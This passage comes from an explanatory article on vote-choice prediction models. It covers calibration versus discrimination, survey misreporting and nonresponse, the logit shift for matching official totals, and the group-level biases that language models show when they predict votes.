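V is the share of the variance in votes that the inputs explain, which is also the Brier skill score of the best possible model. The formula applies for V up to one-third. If demographics explain 5% of the variance, no method that uses only demographics can have an AUC above 0.63. The limit is 0.68 at 10% and 0.83 at one-third. The actual limit may be lower, because the formula assumes the most favorable case, in which the values of q are evenly spread.

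Nobody knows V, because nobody knows q. The analyst can only estimate V with the best model available, and a better model might give a higher estimate. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) argue that how predictable an outcome is depends on what information has been measured. They conclude that researchers can never know whether they have reached the limit, since they can't know what data or methods will exist later. For votes, party identification shows how far a new input can move the apparent limit.

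Still, better inputs don't always exist. Lundberg and colleagues studied a contest in which hundreds of researchers predicted teenagers' school grades at 15 from 12,942 survey answers collected between birth and age 9. The best model explained only 19% of the variance. Lundberg's team then interviewed 40 of the families to learn what the models had missed. They found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Much of what mattered happened after age 9, such as the death of a parent, or a boy taking his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. A voter's choice can likewise depend on events after the survey. Yan and Rahal note that someone's vote is easier to predict at the next election than three elections from now.

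### What a calibrated model with a low AUC is good for

Those who put calibration first attribute a calibrated model's low AUC to the voters and the inputs. If 64% of the people with certain characteristics vote for R, then 0.64 is the right prediction for them, and a more extreme one would be wrong. Van Dalen makes this argument about medical risk scores, and adds that a tool with an AUC above what its risk distribution implies must be less accurate. That is true only while the inputs stay the same. Model C is as well calibrated as B but has a much higher AUC because it uses more information. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes a general trade-off between calibration and discrimination as a misconception.

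A calibrated model with a low AUC can estimate totals, or the vote within groups that it handles correctly, even when its individual predictions are very poor. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reconstructs parties' vote shares from demographic profiles, although it cites benchmarks in which language models get only 30–40% of individual survey respondents right. The method works as long as the individual errors don't mostly favor the same party.

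Those who put discrimination first reply that a campaign has to decide whose door to knock on, and that why the model can't tell two voters apart makes no difference to a canvasser. To remind 100 R voters to vote, a campaign would have to contact about 200 people chosen with model A, 156 from the upper group of model B, or 104 from the top group of model C. It would also remind 100 D voters with A, 56 with B, and 4 with C. The reminders to D voters cancel the benefit of using A entirely, so A is no use for turnout work, but B is of some use if contacts are cheap.

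Weak inputs are an even bigger problem for persuasion. Campaigns often look for persuadable voters in the middle of the range of predicted support, as Hare and Kutsuris note. But a voter can get a prediction near 0.50 because they are undecided or because the inputs are too weak to show which side they are on. Model A gives all 1,000 voters 0.50, even though 900 of them belong to groups that each vote 96% one way, as model C shows. A campaign that sent persuasion mail to everyone in A's middle range would spend 90% of its mail budget on those groups.

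The discrimination-first side is right about the canvasser's question, because knowing why the AUC is low doesn't improve B's list. But the reason matters to anyone trying to improve the model. If a more flexible method raises the AUC, the campaign can get a better list from the data it already has. If only new inputs raise it, the campaign should spend its money on party registration records or on asking voters what they think.

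## Whether the probabilities hold outside the survey

A calibration plot for a vote-choice model normally compares its predictions with the answers of held-out survey respondents. A pollster or campaign wants to use the same probabilities for millions of people who weren't interviewed, often in a future election. The plot can't show whether the probabilities are calibrated for those people, because the held-out respondents come from the same survey as the people in the fitting data. Both groups agreed to an interview, voted in the same election, and misreport their votes in the same way.

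### Reported votes and actual votes

If some respondents misreport their votes, a model can match the survey and still be wrong about the ballots. Suppose 5% of the voters on each side name the other candidate, by mistake or on purpose. Model C gives 450 voters a probability of 0.96, and 432 of them vote for R. Only about 411 of the 450, or 91.4%, will report an R vote. A calibration plot drawn from the reports makes C look overconfident by nearly five points, although its probabilities match the ballots exactly. A model that had learned from the reports would give these voters 0.914 and look perfectly calibrated on held-out respondents, even though 96% of these voters chose R.

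R's total is unchanged here because 25 R voters report a vote for D and 25 D voters report a vote for R. Misreports in only one direction would change it. If 5% of D voters say they chose R and no R voter says they chose D, 525 of the thousand voters report a vote for R. A model built on these answers overestimates R's share by 2.5 points, and the held-out answers contain the same error.

Surveys also overstate turnout, as Ghitza and Gelman point out. Voter files can correct that, but not reports of vote choice. Ghitza and Gelman's respondents gave their preferences between March 1 and the day before the 2012 election, so the model also assumes that a preference stated in the spring is equivalent to a vote in November.

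### People who do not answer surveys

Whether someone answers a survey can depend on whom they support. Within any group of voters, Bayes' rule gives

odds of R among respondents = odds of R among all voters × (response rate of R voters / response rate of D voters)

Suppose 9% of R voters and 11% of D voters answer the survey. The ratio is 0.82 and its logarithm is −0.2, so in every group the logit of R support is 0.2 lower among respondents than among voters. In model B's upper group, 64% of voters support R, but only 59.3% of respondents do. In the lower group the figures are 36% and 31.5%. A model fitted to this survey will predict 0.593 and 0.315, and both predictions will match the held-out respondents. But averaging the predictions over the electorate puts R at 45.4%, when the true figure is 50%.

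Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) would not fix this error, because it corrects the mix of groups in a survey. Here that mix is nearly right, but the probability within each group is wrong.

Gelman and colleagues describe both kinds of error. Polls in some midwestern states overestimated Hillary Clinton's support in 2016 by several points, partly because they included too many highly educated people and the pollsters didn't adjust for it. Adjusting for education is easy once someone thinks of it. But much of the small movement in polls during a campaign comes from changes in how willing each side's supporters are to answer, and adjusting for demographic groups doesn't remove that, however many are included. Gelman and colleagues also cite research on presidential, Senate and governors' races in which state polls missed the result by about twice their stated margin of error.

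### Swings that move all voters together

Even a survey with a perfect sample and perfect answers describes only one election. Suppose model B is calibrated at one election, but every voter's logit is 0.2 lower at the next, perhaps because the economy did badly under a president from R's party.

| Group | Predicted probability | Share for R at the next election |
|---|---|---|
| Upper 500 | 0.64 | 0.593 |
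| Lower 500 | 0.36 | 0.315 |
| All 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.454 |

R goes from a tie to a nine-point defeat. The AUC stays at 0.64, and the Brier score rises only from 0.2304 to 0.2308. On a calibration plot from the new election, both points would lie almost five percentage points below the diagonal, but nobody can draw that plot until the election is over.

The percentages are the same as in the nonresponse example because multiplying everyone's odds by 0.82 has the same effect, whatever the cause. After an election, an analyst who sees only a gap between the predicted and actual totals can't tell whether voters changed their minds or the survey had reached the wrong people.

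Surveying more people about the last election doesn't make predictions for the next one much more accurate. Suppose elections typically swing by about 0.2 on the logit scale, in either direction. If a pollster uses 1,000 respondents from the last election to predict the next, sampling error alone typically moves R's share by 1.5 points, and the swing raises the typical error to 4.8 points. With 10,000 respondents, sampling error falls to 0.5 points, but the typical total error is still 4.6. All 10,000 people voted in the same election, so their answers don't show how much the next one will differ.

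Checking a forecast in many states doesn't solve this problem, because states swing together. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight published a calibration graph based on hundreds of thousands of predictions, covering every state on every date with a forecast. Gelman and colleagues point out that those predictions concerned far fewer outcomes, from only a few election years.

### Forecasting the next election from demographics

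Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, measured how well demographic vote-choice models carry over from one election to the next. They used American National Election Studies data from every presidential election from 1952 to 2020, with between 811 and 6,119 voters in each. For each election, they fitted a logistic regression on age, gender, race, income, education and the population density of the voter's congressional district, then applied it to voters in later elections and averaged the predicted probabilities. A real forecaster would be at a disadvantage compared with this test, because they wouldn't know in advance what the next electorate would look like or which groups would turn out.

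The forecasts for the next election were still only about as accurate as assuming that the last result would repeat itself. Their typical error was 22.1% larger than the error from predicting a 50–50 split every time. Forecasts up to five elections ahead were no better.

The basic model's typical error on individual votes was 7% smaller than that of a model that gives everyone the same probability. Adding religion, region, occupation and other facts, and replacing the regression with a random forest, made the error 18% smaller. The forecasts of later elections were no more accurate, so a pollster who chose the model with the best discrimination within one election would not have got a better estimate of the next.

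Calvo and colleagues trace the failure partly to how slowly the electorate's makeup changes. The typical change their model predicted from one election to the next was about an eighth of the typical actual change. Groups also changed how they voted, and parties changed their platforms, often in the direction demographic trends would suggest. A model fitted to how each group voted in one election can't account for either change.

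They also fitted models to county totals instead of individual respondents, and these forecast large changes that never happened. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from the 2016 election. If every adult had gone from being a high-school graduate to being a college graduate, the county model implies that the Republican share would have been 56 points lower, compared with 18 points lower in the individual model. Counties with many graduates differ from other counties in more than education, and the county model attributes the effects of all those differences to education. Social scientists call this mistake the ecological fallacy.

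The 50–50 guess does well partly because recent American presidential elections have been close. For Congress, repeating the last result beat the 50–50 guess, though the demographic models were no better there either. The study contains only 17 pairs of consecutive presidential elections, and its claim covers only the period studied. Misreported votes don't explain the result, since the demographic forecasts lost to the 50–50 guess by even more when Calvo and colleagues scored them against official returns.

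### The logit shift

Official results provide a check that a survey can't, because they count real ballots from everyone who voted. An analyst can add up the predicted probabilities of a county's voters and compare the sum with R's official vote. If the two differ, the usual correction is the logit shift, which adds the same constant δ to every voter's logit in the county:

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + δ

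The analyst chooses the δ that makes the new probabilities add up to R's actual number of votes. A higher δ always gives a higher sum, so a computer can find the right value quickly by trial and error.

After the swing against R, model B's predictions add up to 500 votes for R, but R gets 454. A δ of −0.2 closes the gap by changing 0.64 to 0.593 and 0.36 to 0.315, which are the actual frequencies. In the nonresponse example, a δ of +0.2 restores 0.64 and 0.36. The shift corrects the predictions exactly in both cases because the error on the logit scale was the same for every voter.

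Platt scaling also works on the logit scale, but fitting it requires data on how individuals voted. The logit shift requires only vote totals, so Ghitza and Gelman could apply it county by county after the 2012 election. Within a county, the shift adds the same constant to every voter's logit, so their ranking and the AUC stay the same. The constant differs between counties, so the ranking of voters from different counties can change, and the national AUC may rise or fall.

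Political scientists often call this "calibrating" a model to known totals. The adjusted model may still not be calibrated in the sense used for a calibration plot, because matching a county's total guarantees only that the average prediction is right in that county. Model D, for example, already predicts the right total, so δ is zero and the adjustment leaves its predictions 21 points off.

### Why the logit shift works

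Rosenman, McCartan and Olivella (2023), in *Recalibration of Predicted Probabilities Using the “Logit Shift”*, give the method a theoretical basis. They treat the original predictions as beliefs held before the election and ask what we should believe about each voter once we know the total. Let T be the number of votes for R in the county. If a given voter chose R, the others must have cast T − 1 votes for R, and if that voter chose D, the others must have cast T. Bayes' rule then gives

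new odds = old odds × P(the others cast T − 1 votes for R) / P(the others cast T votes for R)

The last fraction depends on everyone except the voter in question. In a group of a thousand, it hardly changes with who is left out, so it is almost the same for everyone. Multiplying everyone's odds by one number is the same as adding one constant to every logit, which is the logit shift. The exact calculation is too slow for a large electorate, so the shift is a useful approximation.

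The shortcut fails for very small groups. Suppose a polling place has two voters, with predictions of 0.64 and 0.36, and R gets exactly one vote. The chance that only the first voter chose R was 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, and the chance that only the second did was 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13. The first voter's new probability should be 0.41/(0.41 + 0.13), or 0.76. The predictions already add up to 1, so the logit shift leaves the first voter's probability at 0.64. The discrepancy shrinks quickly as voters are added. Rosenman and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations in which the actual vote was 20% below the expected one, and the methods gave nearly identical results even with 100 voters. An average American precinct has about 1,000.

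A good approximation to the exact update is useful only where the exact update is appropriate. The exact update assumes that people vote independently, with the probabilities that the model gave them. But in a large county, the chance variation in independent choices would nearly cancel out, so the misses of several points that are common in real elections must come from errors that many voters share. The theory doesn't determine what form those errors take. Correcting for them by adding a constant δ to everyone's log odds further assumes that the swing or the nonresponse changed everyone's odds by the same factor.

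### When the logit shift makes predictions worse

Rosenman and colleagues give an example in which a model understates how differently Black and White voters vote. Its errors for the two groups are in opposite directions, so one constant can't correct both. The table shows this example for an electorate that is 80% White.

| Voters | True share for R | Original prediction | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
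| White (80%) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Black (20%) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The shift makes the total exactly right and reduces the error for White voters from 10 points to 4, but it increases the error for Black voters from 10 points to 17. When Rosenman and colleagues simulated precincts that were 70%, 80% and 90% White, the shift improved the predictions for White voters and worsened them for Black voters in all three settings. The predictions for Black voters worsened most in the 90% White precincts.

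They recommend shifting the probabilities within the smallest areas that report results, because smaller areas tend to be more homogeneous. In the 2020 census, 38.7% of American adults belonged to a racial or ethnic minority within their state, 35.3% within their county and only 12.9% within their census block.

But smaller areas also have noisier totals. Rosenman and colleagues point out that if every original probability is exactly right, the shift will almost always make them worse, because the actual total differs from the expected one by chance. Chance typically moves R's share by 1.5 points among 1,000 of model B's voters and by 4.8 points among 100, and the shift changes everyone's probability to match. So if the model was only a point or two off to begin with, a precinct can be too small for the adjustment to be worth making, even when it is large enough for the shortcut to be accurate.

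A total also gives almost no information about how spread out the predictions should be. Rosenman and colleagues tested cases where the predictions ranked voters correctly but had a differently shaped distribution from the true probabilities. The shift barely improved the predictions when the two distributions had the same average, and it helped most when the average prediction was wrong. In every case, it relies on the original model to rank people correctly.

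### Using one race to correct another

Once an analyst has adjusted a model to match a county's result, comparing the two again can't test the model, because they agree by construction. Other races on the same ballot can provide a test. In November 2022, Michigan voters chose a governor and a secretary of state and voted on Proposition 3, which concerned abortion rights. Researchers had asked 2,504 people in the state about all three that fall. The respondents were a convenience sample of people who had just finished another online survey.

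The researchers estimated each county's vote by MRP, and the estimates were too Republican. They then found the logit shift that made the governor's race come out right in each county and used it to predict the shifts for the other two contests. If the survey has too few Democrats in a county, it should miss in the same direction on every partisan question. How much of the governor's shift carries over depends on how closely the county differences in the two races go together:

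shift for the other race = correlation × (spread of the other race / spread of the governor's race) × shift for the governor's race

The spread here is the standard deviation of the county differences that remain after the model accounts for demographics and past votes. The correlation between the races for governor and secretary of state was nearly 0.7. If the two races had equal spreads, a county that needed a shift of 0.20 for governor would get about 0.14 for secretary of state.

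| County estimates | Before | After using the governor's race |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of state, average lean toward the Republican | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Secretary of state, range of errors in the Democratic share | −24.8 to +11.4 | −8.7 to +3.0 |
| Proposition 3, average size of error | 7.0 points | 2.8 points |

The average size of the county errors fell by 65% for secretary of state and by 60% for Proposition 3. Adding the result for secretary of state as a second correction lowered the Proposition 3 error only slightly more, to 2.4 points, because the two partisan races provide much the same information.

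This is good evidence that official results in one race can correct the county totals in another. The conditions were favorable, since all three contests were on the same ballot and voting followed party lines. The method also assumes that opinions are related to each other in the same way among respondents as among everyone else, but people who answer political surveys tend to have more consistent opinions than people who don't. The results don't test individual probabilities, because the only official figures are totals.

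### Language models that predict votes

Language models have become a popular way to predict survey answers, and they raise all of these problems again. A researcher describes a respondent to the model (a 43-year-old woman with a college degree, say) and asks how this person voted. There are two main ways to get a probability. One is to read off the probabilities of the candidates' names, called token probabilities, since the model computes a probability for every possible next word. The other is to ask the model to write a percentage for each candidate, which gives stated probabilities.

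Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods, including both of these, on ten open-weight models. They generated 32 million answers to four surveys, three of which asked about votes in the American election of 2016 and the German elections of 2017 and 2025. They included 2025 because the older surveys might have been in the models' training data, in which case no respondent is really held out. They scored individual predictions with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds each party's voters without mislabeling others. They scored groups with the total variation distance, which for two candidates is the error in R's share.

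| Stated minus token probabilities | US 2016 | Germany 2017 | Germany 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual score (higher is better) | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.22 |
| Error in group shares (lower is better) | −0.03 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

Stated probabilities did better on both measures, although the group-level difference for the United States is small enough that it could be due to chance. Part of the individual-level gap exists because token probabilities more often gave no valid answer, especially with models that write out their reasoning first, and Ahnert and colleagues counted those cases as wrong. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models reproduce the distribution of human answers, also found stated probabilities better for every model trained to follow instructions. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, did reasonably well with token probabilities, so the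 later training seems to distort them.

These results don't show which kind of probability is better calibrated for individual voters. Macro-F1 uses only the most likely answer, so a prediction of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. The group measure uses only averages, so models A, B, C and D would all tie for their thousand voters, but their Brier scores would differ. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) used Brier scores and log loss to evaluate stated distributions of answers to general social surveys. The language models predicted individuals' answers worse than simple baselines did, even though they reproduced the answers of whole groups well. In research on factual questions, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether token or stated confidence looks better can depend on how they are compared, even for the same answers.

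### Fine-tuning on biased samples

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a particular set of examples. *Learning from Convenience Samples* tests whether this can make up for a bad sample, using reported votes in Germany's 2017 election. In each test, the model predicted the votes of a random 20% of all respondents. The training data were either the remaining 80% or just one group from it: students (6% of all respondents), residents of the eastern state of Thuringia (5%), or the unemployed (2%).

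Small Llama models fine-tuned on the full 80% of the data did about as well as CatBoost and other ordinary methods. When trained only on students, they predicted individual votes better than the ordinary methods and came closer to the parties' national shares, presumably because they already contained some information about how older Germans vote. When trained only on Thuringians, the largest fine-tuned model predicted individual votes better, but its party shares were about as far off as those of the ordinary methods. The fine-tuned models had no advantage when the training data included only unemployed people, and GPT-4o did best there without fine-tuning.

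This is an improvement for two kinds of biased sample, but the test was easier than the problem a pollster faces. The researchers made their biased samples by selecting from a good survey, so everyone in the target had also agreed to an interview. The test doesn't show what happens when R's supporters refuse to be interviewed.

Comparing predictions with an official result doesn't necessarily show whether the probabilities hold outside the survey, because a model may have learned the result in training. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* estimated the parties' shares in the 2021 Czech election from 3,880 survey profiles, multiplying each party's stated probability by the stated probability of voting. The researchers compared these estimates with both the respondents' claimed votes and the official results. The models' training data extended to October 2023 or later, so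 the researchers also asked the models for the election result without any profile, to see how much of it they had learned in training.

### Accurate individuals and wrong groups

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, show how much a model's accuracy on individual votes can differ from its accuracy on group totals. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model the profiles of American respondents from 2012, 2016 and 2020, including race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For the 5,141 voters in 2020, both models got about 85% of individual votes right, and the overall Democratic share was off by only 3.1 points for Claude and 1.4 for Llama.

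The errors for particular groups were much larger. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among men was 8.5 points too low in 2012, 9.4 in 2016 and 10.6 in 2020, while its estimate for women was too high each time. The gap it predicted between men and women was about three times the real one. Both models also overestimated the Democratic share among Native American voters by almost 14 points in 2020, though that group had only 89 people.

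Accuracy can't reveal such errors, because it ignores their direction. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men vote for the Democrat, and a model labels 850 of the men correctly, an accuracy of 85%. If it mislabels 75 Democrats and 75 Republicans, the predicted Democratic share is right. If it mislabels 125 Democrats and 25 Republicans, the predicted share is 40% instead of 50%.

Asking each model five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, since Claude gave the same vote all five times for more than 99% of respondents. The share of its runs that pick the Democrat is therefore nearly always 0 or 1. That share is badly overconfident as a probability, because the vote is right only about 85% of the time. Telling Claude not to underrepresent racial communities roughly doubled its largest racial error in 2012 and 2020. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut its largest gender error by 42% with almost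 no loss of accuracy, but leaving out race made the racial errors larger.

The logit shift couldn't repair these predictions, because a probability of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit and adding a constant doesn't change it. The shift would also fail to correct less extreme probabilities with the same group errors. Qi and colleagues found that Claude's overall Democratic share was too low in 2020, so a shift that fixed the total would move everyone toward the Democrat. That would improve the estimate for men but worsen the estimate for women, which was already 3.5 points too Democratic.
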